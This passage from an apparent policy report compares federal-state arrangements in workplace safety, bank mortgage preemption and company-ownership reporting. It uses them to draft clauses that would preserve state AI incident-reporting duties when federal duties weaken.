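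The right-to-know law is hard to reconcile with these rulings because it tells each governor to appoint an emergency commission. No court appears to have struck down that provision, and states have largely cooperated, but someone drafting an AI statute should not copy it. Justice O'Connor, who joined the majority in *Printz*, noted that the Court had not decided whether Congress may require states merely to supply information.

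### Three versions for AI

A statute modeled on workplace safety could read:

"(1) The Secretary shall approve a State program to enforce the reporting duties of this Act if it is at least as effective as the federal program. (2) An approved program shall use the federal definitions but may set shorter deadlines. (3) A developer shall file every report with the Secretary, who shall send each approved State a copy within 24 hours."

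Under duty B (reporting incidents to a state office), California could require a report within 24 hours even if the federal act allowed 72, but it would have to drop its injury condition if the federal definition had none. Under duty C (registering training runs and clusters), approved states would all use one federal register.

A building site is in one state, but an AI developer may train a model in several states and sell it in every state. Under this design, the act would need to name a lead state for each developer, most naturally the one where it has its head office. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their head offices in California, so California would do most of the supervision and other states might have no developers to supervise.

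The right-to-know model avoids federal approval:

"(1) A developer shall send each incident report at the same time to the Secretary and to every State office that has asked for them. (2) Each year the developer shall send the register entry for a cluster to the State where the cluster is located, and the entry for a training run to the State where the developer has its head office. (3) This Act does not preempt State reporting laws, but a developer may use the federal form to report the same facts to any State."

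The words "has asked" keep paragraph 1 voluntary for states. Paragraph 3 should avoid a challenge under *Murphy* because it gives developers a right rather than giving orders to legislatures.

A version of the car waiver would start from a ceiling:

"(1) Without a waiver, no State may require a developer to report incidents, training runs or clusters. (2) The Secretary shall grant California a waiver if its reporting duties, taken together, are at least as protective as the federal ones. (3) Any other State may adopt duties identical to those that a waiver covers. (4) The Secretary may not withdraw a waiver."

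Because paragraph 2 compares the duties as a whole, California could keep a slower deadline if it covered more incidents. Paragraph 4 would prevent a repeat of 2019, when the EPA partly withdrew a California emissions waiver, but not of 2025, when Congress overturned California waivers under the Congressional Review Act. Adding that a waiver "is not a rule under the Congressional Review Act" would help in court, but a Senate majority decided that question for itself in 2025 and could do so again.

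| Model | Duty B: incidents | Duty C: training runs and clusters | What a hostile federal office could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| State plan | Approved states enforce the federal duty, with shorter deadlines if they choose | Approved states share one federal register | Delay approval, or begin proceedings to withdraw it |
| Direct filing | Any state that asks gets the report when the Secretary does | The state with the cluster or the head office gets the entry | Little, since the reports do not pass through it |
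| Waiver | California may widen the duty and others may copy it | California may create a register and others may copy it | Refuse a waiver and make the state sue |

Direct filing is the best of the three for incident reports, because a state does not have to rely on the federal office to forward them. Its main drawback is that it creates more copies of each report, so it suits short incident reports better than detailed accounts of a developer's security.

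### Fifty administrators or a few

The case for many state programs is much weaker in frontier AI than in workplace safety. The 29 workplace plans averaged about 1,300 inspections each in 2025. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its AI thresholds. Even if that number has since doubled and each company files ten incident reports a year, fifty full state programs would all be studying the same 300 reports.

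States would also compete for the same specialists. If each state hired five, 250 people would be supervising perhaps 30 companies. States already struggle to keep workplace inspectors, who are far easier to find. GAO, which also studied the car waivers, found that trained inspectors often left for better pay in private companies or the federal government. Nearly half of the 22 full programs reported that at least 40% of their safety inspectors had under five years' service. An engineer who can judge whether a developer has properly explained a model's escape could earn several times a state salary by working for that developer.

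A single federal office would need fewer staff but would leave no backup if it shrank or lost interest. OSHA, for example, planned only 20,855 inspections for fiscal year 2026, almost a third fewer than it carried out the year before, while the state programs expected to hold steady at 38,642.

Congress should let every state receive reports and sue over missing ones, but expect only a few to judge the reports' technical content. Receiving a one-page report takes a duty officer and a secure inbox, and state attorneys general already have lawyers who can enforce a deadline. Congress need not single out the few states that judge technical content, as it singled out California in car-emission law. It could instead set a test open to any state, such as the workplace act's requirement of "qualified personnel", which would probably rule out most states. Ohio and other states have argued that California's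 special status violates the equality of the states. A federal appeals court rejected that claim in 2024, but an open test would avoid the argument.

States could also share experts. California, New York and Illinois already ask developers for nearly the same information, so one technical team could serve all three:

"Two or more States may run one program together, and the Secretary shall pay half its cost."

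An administration that disliked the program could ask Congress to cut the federal share. OSHA's 2027 budget request would reduce grants for state plans by $4.8 million. Fees from developers, which New York and Illinois already plan to charge, would be steadier than federal money.

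## Bank lending: federal preemption before the 2008 crisis

In 2004 a federal bank regulator exempted national banks from state laws against abusive mortgages and offered only looser federal rules in their place. Some of the loans those banks made in the affected states then became riskier relative to loans from lenders that still had to follow state law. This is the best evidence from any of the older fields on what can happen when weak federal rules displace state rules. But the measured effect covers only one part of the mortgage market, and the exemption was probably a minor cause of the 2008 financial crisis.

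### The state laws and the 2004 rule

North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory lending in 1999. Such laws typically restricted high fees, penalties for paying off a loan early, and balloon payments (large sums due at the end of a loan). Some also required lenders to check that a borrower could afford the payments. A 1994 federal statute imposed similar limits, but only on loans so expensive that lenders made almost none of them in the mid-2000s, as Ding, Quercia and colleagues explain in *The Preemption Effect* (2010). The paper counts 20 states, plus the District of Columbia, with laws stricter than the federal one.

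The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. In August 2003 it exempted one bank and its mortgage subsidiary from Georgia's law, and in January 2004 it published a general exemption that took effect on 12 February. National banks no longer had to follow state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" their lending. The OCC's *Special Interest* (2004) gives state licensing and limits on loan terms as examples. The agency that supervised federal savings institutions had adopted a similar exemption in 1996.

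National banks still had to follow some federal rules. The 2004 rule banned unfair and deceptive practices, as the OCC (2004) pointed out in its news release, and barred loans based mainly on the value of the house without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. These were general principles, whereas state laws restricted particular loan terms. Federal regulators dealt with careless lending mostly through nonbinding guidelines, examinations and orders to individual banks. Ding and colleagues describe these methods as less strict than state law and harder for outsiders to see.

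States also lost much of their ability to monitor these lenders. Michigan required banks' mortgage subsidiaries to register with the state and submit to its supervision. Wachovia Mortgage gave up its registration after becoming a wholly owned subsidiary of a national bank. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank, N.A.* (2007), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that Michigan's requirements did not apply to the company. The OCC (2007) welcomed the decision for freeing such subsidiaries from state "licensing, reporting, and visitorial regimes" (visitorial powers are powers to inspect a company's books). A state that can no longer require reports, as well as no longer enforce its rules, will find it harder to notice that federal supervision is failing.

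### What happened to the loans

Ding and colleagues compared loans from national banks and their subsidiaries with loans from independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey state law, in states with and without strict lending laws, before and after the 2004 rule. If market conditions alone had changed, loans from both kinds of lender should have deteriorated about equally in the strict states. If the national banks' loans deteriorated more, that would suggest the exemption had an effect.

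The final sample contained about 1.1 million 30-year mortgages that lenders in 47 states made between 2002 and 2006. All were subprime or similar loans that lenders had packaged and sold to investors. The study counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. It controlled for credit scores, house prices, unemployment and other risks.

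The clearest effect was on fixed-rate refinance loans, which replace a homeowner's existing mortgage. Before the rule, the odds of default on such a loan from a national bank were 35% lower in strict states than in other states. Afterward they were only 14% lower, so the relative odds rose by about a third. The study's figures imply that the relative odds for independent companies rose by about a tenth. Dividing out that increase leaves a rise of about 20%, which the study attributes to preemption. That would raise a 12% default rate, the sample average for these loans, to about 14%.

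The effect on adjustable-rate refinancing was close to zero. On home purchase loans, national banks did about as well as the independent companies or slightly better. Ding and colleagues suggest that the exemption changed less for purchase loans because state laws had restricted them less. That is plausible, but it does not explain the near-zero effect on adjustable-rate refinancing, where more than a quarter of the loans defaulted.

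Loan terms also worsened. Before the rule, national banks' odds of giving a fixed-rate refinancing loan risky features were about a third as high in strict states as elsewhere. By 2005 and 2006, they were about half as high, a relative increase of about 50%. The same ratio rose by about 18% for independent companies. This comparison did not control for differences between borrowers.

Di Maggio and Kermani (2015), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, also tested the rule by comparing counties where national banks had a large market share with counties where they had a small one. In states with predatory-lending laws, counties with a large national-bank share had a larger boom in lending and house prices and then a deeper bust. These results support the view that the exemption changed how much banks lent, although more lending does not necessarily mean worse loans.

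### How much blame the rule deserves

Many of the worst lenders were not national banks. Ding and colleagues found that independent mortgage companies' loans performed worse than national banks' loans for every loan type and period, even though state law still applied to those companies. Washington Mutual and IndyMac, two large lenders that failed in 2008, were federal savings institutions. They were also exempt from state lending laws, but under the 1996 rule, which the study did not test.

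Other causes of the crisis were larger than preemption. House prices fell across much of the country, and investors' demand for mortgage securities had made careless lending profitable for years. Both also did damage in states without strict lending laws, where the 2004 rule had little state law to preempt.

The study left out loans that banks kept on their own books and loans that had ended in payoff or foreclosure before December 2006. The group of national banks also changed. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the rule, and national banks bought independent mortgage companies. Part of the measured decline may therefore come from riskier lenders joining the group, rather than from a change in how the original banks behaved. That would still count against the rule if those lenders switched to escape state law.

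Advocates have sometimes relied on weaker numbers. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Allowing National Banks to Ignore State Lending Laws Encouraged Risky Lending* notes that national banks' share of subprime lending in the stricter states rose from 9% to 20% between 2004 and 2007. But many independent subprime lenders had collapsed by 2007, which would have raised national banks' share even if those banks had not lent more.

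*A Defense of the Doctrine of Preemption* (2024) argues that the costs of making national banks follow the laws of 50 states would far exceed the benefits. The studies of loan defaults cannot settle this, because they did not measure what borrowers gained from uniform rules, such as cheaper or easier credit.

There is fairly good evidence that the exemption made one common type of loan riskier in states that had tried to restrict it. The evidence that the exemption explains the national crisis is much weaker. This history justifies guarding against a weak federal standard in an AI law, but it doesn't show that every federal ceiling causes harm.

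Researchers could measure the damage partly because a separate federal law, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, still required lenders to report their loans. If an AI law ended state incident reports and the federal reports then lapsed, nobody outside the companies would have comparable data.

### The repair of 2010

Congress tightened the rules on bank preemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Under the section titled *State law preemption standards for national banks and subsidiaries clarified*, a state consumer finance law yields only if it discriminates against national banks, if certain other federal laws preempt it, or if it "prevents or significantly interferes with" a bank's use of its powers. The section also:

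- limits the OCC to case-by-case decisions about a particular state law and other states' equivalent laws
- requires substantial evidence, on the record, for each finding that a bank need not follow a state law
- requires the OCC to review each decision, with public comment, at least every five years
- applies state law to banks' subsidiaries again, which reverses the result in *Watters*
- lets state attorneys general sue national banks in court to enforce laws that still apply to them

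The section does not require a federal standard to be in place before state law is preempted. Elsewhere in the act, Congress filled this gap for mortgages by requiring lenders to check that borrowers can repay and by creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. On other subjects, the OCC can still preempt a state law without a federal rule to replace it. The section also sets no consequence if the OCC misses a five-year review, and it has no clause that restores state law if a federal protection ends.

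### Cantero and the regulator's return

A dispute over escrow accounts has tested these safeguards. Many lenders collect money for property taxes and insurance every month and hold it in escrow until the bills are due. New York requires lenders to pay at least 2% interest on this money, while federal law generally lets the states or the bank decide whether to pay interest.

In *Cantero v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a test that would have preempted almost any state law regulating national banks. It told the Second Circuit to make "a practical assessment of the nature and degree of the interference" by comparing New York's law with those in earlier cases. In May 2026 the Second Circuit again found the law preempted. The First and Ninth Circuits had ruled for the states on similar laws.

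Meanwhile the OCC had begun issuing preemption decisions again after more than a decade, as Mondaq's *OCC Preemption Decision and Final Rule Regarding Mortgage Escrow Account State Laws* notes. The OCC's *Preemption Determination* (2026), issued in May, displaces New York's law requiring interest on escrow accounts and those of 13 other states and territories. A companion rule, *Real Estate Lending Escrow Accounts* (2026), leaves interest to each bank's business judgment, and the OCC cites that freedom as a federal power that the state laws conflict with. As in *Durnell*, a federal decision not to require something helps to stop a state from requiring it.

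The determination shows how little an agency may need to do to satisfy Dodd-Frank's safeguards. The OCC analyzed New York's law and applied the result to the other 13 laws. It treated "substantial evidence" as mainly a legal test and relied on no technical studies or data. It promised to carry out the periodic reviews "at the appropriate time".

The OCC has some support for this approach. The statute lets it group equivalent laws, and the Second Circuit agreed that preemption does not depend on evidence of a law's real-world effects. The escrow laws may also matter less to borrowers than they seem. One commenter submitted a study of Iowa, which had repealed its interest requirement, and concluded that lenders had recovered most of the interest through higher fees. Still, an evidence requirement is a weak safeguard if an agency can meet it without data.

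The OCC moved even faster against an Illinois law that bars card-processing fees on the tax and tip portions of a purchase. In April 2026, while an appeal over the law was pending, it issued an *Order Preempting the Illinois Interchange Fee Prohibition Act* before taking public comments. The Seventh Circuit then vacated a ruling that had upheld the law's main restriction and told the trial court to consider the OCC's actions, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *OCC Preempts Illinois Interchange Fee Law* (2026).

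*OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court* (Sanneh, 2026) reports critics' view that the OCC was reviving an approach Congress had curtailed after the crisis. Ten states sued over the escrow rules in August, according to *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption* (Finkelstein, 2026). On 5 October the Supreme Court asked for the administration's views on whether to hear the escrow cases, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Trump Admin's Views In Escrow-Interest Fight*. The Court does not appear to have decided by early December.

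### Clauses that bring state law back

An AI reporting law with a ceiling could fail in a similar way if the federal duties weakened while the ban on state duties stayed in place. An agency can cut back a reporting duty without a vote in Congress, as the Treasury Department did with company-ownership reports. An expiry date like the one in the June 2026 draft would not help until that date arrived. Congress can instead tie the ban to the federal duty:

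"(1) This Act displaces a State reporting duty for a developer only while a federal duty to report the same facts is in force for that developer. A federal duty is not in force while it is repealed, blocked by a court, suspended or waived, or while the Secretary has announced that violations will not be penalized."

No official has to declare that this trigger has been met. A state can enforce its own law, and if the developer objects, a judge can check the statute, the court order or the Secretary's announcement. Like the reporting exception modeled on the chemicals act, the clause also covers a Secretary who removes a category of incident from the federal definition. It would not cover a longer deadline, so Congress should add:

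"(2) If the Secretary lengthens a reporting deadline beyond the one in this Act as enacted, a State may enforce its own deadline."

A duty that exists on paper but that nobody enforces is harder to deal with. A year without penalties could mean that the federal office is asleep or that every developer is complying. If the Secretary decided which, the office would be judging itself. If each state decided, one attorney general could bring back state law over a trivial lapse. Courts are also poorly placed to decide, because under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) they normally refuse to review an agency's choice not to enforce. Congress could avoid the general question by setting a deadline for action on a particular complaint:

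"(3) A State attorney general may notify the Secretary that a developer appears to have missed a report. If, after 60 days, the United States has not obtained the report, sued the developer or published reasons for finding no violation, the State may demand the report under its own law. A court may set aside reasons that the evidence does not support."

A state can use this clause only if it learns about the incident, perhaps from a whistleblower or a victim. A fourth trigger would cover an office that has stopped working altogether:

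"(4) The Secretary shall publish each quarter the number of reports received and investigations opened. If the figures are more than 30 days late, State reporting duties apply until the Secretary publishes them."

Finally, if Congress lets the Secretary decide which state duties the act displaces, it should put the burden of inaction on the federal office, which Dodd-Frank did not do:

"(5) A decision that this Act displaces a State duty must identify the federal duty that requires the same facts. The decision expires after five years unless the Secretary renews it after public comment."

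| What revives the state duty | Who decides that it has happened | How a reluctant federal office could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal, suspension or waiver | A judge, from public documents | Stop enforcing without announcing it |
| Longer federal deadline | A judge, by comparing two dates | Keep the deadline but ignore late reports |
| No action on a missed report | The calendar, or a judge if the Secretary gives reasons | Obtain a thin report that technically complies |
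| Missing quarterly figures | The calendar | Publish figures but do nothing with the reports |
| Decision not renewed after five years | The calendar | Renew it after a superficial review |

Congress might prefer to have a neutral body such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) make the finding, but that would be risky if the finding itself changed which law applies. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give the power to execute a law to an officer it can remove, and Congress can remove the head of the GAO.

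Developers would need fair notice, so the statute could provide that a state duty revived under the first, second, fourth or fifth clause applies only to events at least 30 days after the trigger. The third clause needs no delay, because the developer would already owe the missing report under federal law.

If the Secretary suspended federal incident reporting for a year from 1 March 2028, California's duty B would apply to incidents from 31 March without a vote in the legislature, as long as the state had kept SB 53 on the books. Duty A would stay displaced because the federal framework duty would still be in force. When the suspension ended, developers would go back to reporting only to the Commerce Department. Switching would take some effort, but a common incident form would keep most of the work the same.

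## Company ownership: the Corporate Transparency Act

In 2021 Congress ordered most small companies in the United States to tell the Treasury Department who owned them, and it let state and local law enforcement use the information. By August 2026 the Treasury had permanently exempted more than 99% of those companies and announced that it would delete their data. The act is still law, and the Treasury did not preempt any state law. But New York's company ownership law also came to cover fewer companies, because it used the federal definitions.

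### What companies had to report

People form companies under state law, and most states never ask who the owners are. A criminal can therefore hide money behind a shell company, and an investigator may need a grand jury subpoena to get the owner's name.

The Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report their beneficial owners, meaning anyone who held at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. Companies formed from 2024 onward also had to report the person who filed the founding papers. The reports went to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. They gave each person's name, date of birth, address and the number of a passport or similar document, according to FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards* (2023). Banks, large operating companies and some other businesses were exempt. FinCEN still expected about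 32 million companies to report in the first year.

### How states could get the data

Federal investigators could search the database on their own authority, but state, local and tribal agencies needed a court's permission. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2023) sets out what a state agency had to do:

- sign an agreement with FinCEN on how it would protect the data
- store the data securely, limit who could see it, keep a record of every request and carry out audits
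- get a court to authorize it to seek the information in a criminal or civil investigation
- certify that it had this authorization and that the information was relevant, and describe what the court had allowed it to seek

The agency could then search the database directly and get results immediately. FinCEN originally proposed that states also submit a copy of the court order and a written justification, but it simplified the process after critics called those steps a barrier. Anyone who knowingly leaked the data faced up to five years in prison, or ten in the worst cases.

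FinCEN planned to open the database in stages, starting with a few federal agencies in 2024 and adding states later. It is unclear whether any state agency had access before the Treasury cut the program back.

### The Treasury's exemption

Court orders blocked the reporting deadlines nationwide in December 2024 and January 2025. The last order ended on 18 February 2025. On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the act against US citizens or domestic companies, and on 26 March a new rule exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report, but they did not have to name their American owners. The rule still covered about 20,000 companies, roughly one in 1,600 of the original total.

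The Treasury could do this because Congress had let it exempt any class of companies whose reports "would not serve the public interest" and would not be highly useful to investigators. Congress required the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security to agree in writing, and both did, but this was a weak safeguard because they served the same president as the Treasury Secretary.

The main argument for the exemption was cost. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) estimated that the exemption would save businesses about $9 billion and 91.5 million hours a year. A simple report took about 90 minutes, but millions of law-abiding owners had to file one. FinCEN admitted that it could not measure the value of the lost information. In 2022 the Treasury had called the lack of timely ownership data a key weakness in its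 defenses against money laundering.

The time AI reporting takes would be a poor reason to cut it back. By the Commerce Department's estimate, its 2024 rule would have taken less than a ten-thousandth of the hours FinCEN expected to save. The rule was still abandoned when the administration changed.

### The final rule and the lawsuit

FinCEN made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026. It also announced that it would delete the information Americans and domestic companies had already reported. In *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues expect a single deletion that will not cover filings made after 10 February 2027.

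The rule took effect the day it was published. GAO's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026) found that FinCEN had no valid exception from the 60-day wait that normally applies to major rules. It also noted that FinCEN did not discuss the executive order on federalism, which directs agencies to consider how their rules affect the states.

Twenty states, including California, New York and Illinois, and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon on 27 October. They argue that FinCEN rewrote the act, skipped required steps and failed to consult the other two departments properly, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). They have also asked the court to stop the deletion while the case continues. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial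 Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting records. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December, and the exemption remains in force.

Other states wanted the act eliminated. In June, more than two dozen Republican attorneys general told the Supreme Court that the act "takes a major swipe at the States' traditional authority" over companies (Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review*, 2026). A small-business group asked the justices to strike it down so that no later administration could revive domestic reporting (Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*). On 5 October, the Court declined to hear the two challenges before it.

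A later Treasury could therefore require the reports again by writing a new rule, but companies would have to refile because the deleted records could not be restored. Investigators might never recover the names of people who owned a company in 2024 and have since sold it.

### How New York's law shrank

New York enacted its LLC Transparency Act in December 2023 to create a second, state-run database of the people who own limited liability companies (LLCs). Pillsbury (2026) calls it the first state law of its kind. A New York investigator with access to that database would not have had to depend on FinCEN's.

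But New York's law incorporates the federal act's definitions of "reporting company", "beneficial owner" and "exempt company" by reference, as Mondaq's *Amendments to New York LLCTA Vetoed* explains. The federal definition of a reporting company excludes any class that the Treasury exempts, so New York's law adopted the exemption too.

In June 2025, before the law took effect, the legislature passed S8432, which would have given New York its own definitions and applied the law to American LLCs again. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 19 December 2025. ArentFox Schiff's *Governor Hochul Veto Keeps New York LLC Transparency Act Limited* quotes her explanation that the state had wanted reports similar to the federal ones without burdening companies further. Hochul also wrote that requiring more than federal law did was not in the state's interest, according to Campolo, Middleton & McCormick's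 *New York LLC Transparency Act*.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers only LLCs formed abroad that are authorized to do business in New York. Those already registered have until 1 January 2027 to file, and they do not have to name American owners. According to Reinvent Albany's *Confirmation Hochul Veto Has Wrecked Key NYS Anti-Money-Laundering Law* (2026), foreign companies make up 0.04% of all LLCs in the United States. The group campaigned for the bill, but its description of the law as functionally nullified seems fair.

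Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the same day as the veto, even though its requirements for frontier developers had no federal equivalent. She was evidently willing to go beyond federal law in regulating a few large AI companies, but not in regulating every small LLC.

### Borrowed definitions in an AI law

New York's frontier law sets its own computing threshold and lists the incidents it covers, so a federal agency cannot narrow it by changing a federal definition. That would change if the legislature replaced the list with the words "'critical safety incident' has the meaning given in the federal Act." If the Secretary of Commerce later removed loss of control from the federal definition, New York's duty to report incidents to a state office (duty B) would stop covering it the same day.

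A federal savings clause would not help, because federal law would not have preempted anything. A clause that revives state duties when federal ones lapse would not help either, because New York's duty would return with the same gap.

Borrowing a federal definition also changes which side has to pass a bill. If New York had written fixed definitions into its ownership law, opponents would have needed a bill to narrow it. Instead, supporters needed a bill to restore the law's broader scope, and the governor vetoed it. A governor who wanted the broader law could have signed the bill, so borrowing did not make the cutback inevitable.

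There are good reasons to borrow. Companies have only one definition to learn, and the state benefits automatically if the federal definition improves. A fixed definition can also go out of date, especially one based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A state can keep most of these advantages by fixing the federal text at a certain date and accepting later changes only if they cover at least as much:

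"'Critical safety incident' has the meaning given in the federal Act and its regulations as they stood on 1 January 2027. The Office may by regulation adopt a later federal definition that covers at least the same incidents and developers."

The words "and its regulations" matter because the Treasury narrowed the Corporate Transparency Act by regulation, without any change to its text. SB 53's equivalence clause offers similar protection, since California must stop accepting a federal incident standard that no longer meets the clause's test.

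### What California would still know

Suppose Congress ends SB 53's incident-reporting requirement and gives California copies of the federal reports instead. In March 2029, the Secretary of Commerce exempts all American developers from incident reporting. In April, thieves steal a model's weights and use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured.

California would probably hear about the attack from the hospital. It might not learn which model the thieves had used, or that they still had the weights and could attack another hospital the next day. The developer would know this but would not have to tell any government. The state would have to rely on:

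- an employee of the developer who decides to speak
- a journalist or security researcher who traces the attack to the model
- a revised safety framework, if developers still have to publish one, which might hint that something had gone wrong
- the state attorney general's power to demand documents, once there is a reason to suspect a particular developer

Under SB 53 as it stands, the developer would have to report the theft within 15 days, because somebody was hurt. California would therefore be worse off than before Congress acted. By contrast, the states that lost access to the ownership database mostly returned to their pre-2024 position, because they had not given up their own reports in exchange for access.

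Investigators of shell companies can also get ownership information from banks, which must still ask many companies who owns them when they open an account. An investigator who knows which bank to ask can subpoena that information. No other business has a comparable duty to record what happens to an AI model. A cloud provider may notice something odd on its servers but may not know that a stolen model caused it.

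The loss would be much smaller if California had not repealed SB 53 and the federal act had a clause reviving state duties whenever a developer became exempt from the federal ones. Without such a clause, the state would have to ask Congress for help or, like the states in the Oregon case, sue the agency and wait for a ruling.

### Automatic copies, requests and court orders

How much California knew about earlier incidents would depend on its access to the federal reports. Congress could have the federal office send every report to the states, let states ask for particular reports, or require states to get a court's permission, as the ownership law does. The table compares these options with a state-law duty to report directly to the state.

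| How the state gets reports | Speed | Secrecy | If federal collection stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic copies | Within a day, if the act sets that deadline | Weakest, since every participating state holds every report | Keeps past reports but gets no new ones |
| On request | Days or weeks, and only if the state knows what to ask for | Better, since fewer copies leave the federal office | Keeps only the reports it requested |
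| Court order | Slowest, since the state needs an investigation and a judge first | Strongest | Keeps only what it obtained for particular cases |
| Direct report under state law | Set by the state | Depends on the state's own safeguards | Keeps past reports and gets new ones |

Requiring court permission made some sense for ownership data, because the database held the addresses of millions of people who were not suspected of anything, and a detective usually starts with the name of a particular company. With AI incidents, a state often learns from the report itself that there is something to investigate. If only the company and the Commerce Department know about a theft, a state official has no way of knowing to ask a judge for the report.

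Access on request has the same weakness, although the federal office could reduce it by sending states a list of each incident's date, developer and type. A state could then request the full report the same day. An emergency procedure like the one in the chemicals act, with the paperwork signed afterward, would keep the request from taking weeks.

Automatic copies are best for warning people, but if every state took part, the federal office would send 15,000 a year, based on the 300 reports a year assumed earlier. That is acceptable only for short reports without technical details, and the FRONTIER Act's opt-in does not separate these from sensitive attachments.

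An AI act could use different terms for different documents:

"(1) The Secretary shall send a copy of each incident report within 24 hours to every State that has agreed to protect it. (2) The Secretary may leave out technical details that would help an attacker, and shall provide them to a State that shows a court it needs them for an investigation. (3) A State may keep its copies even if the Secretary stops collecting reports or deletes the originals. (4) The Secretary may not exempt a developer from reporting critical safety incidents."

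Paragraph 3 keeps a federal office that erases its own records from erasing the states' copies too, which it might otherwise do through the terms of the confidentiality agreements. Paragraph 4 withholds the power that the Treasury used in 2025, so only Congress could legally end the reporting requirement. A Secretary could still announce that nobody will be penalized for failing to file, as the Treasury did more than three weeks before its rule took effect. California would still need its own reporting duty to enforce if that happened.
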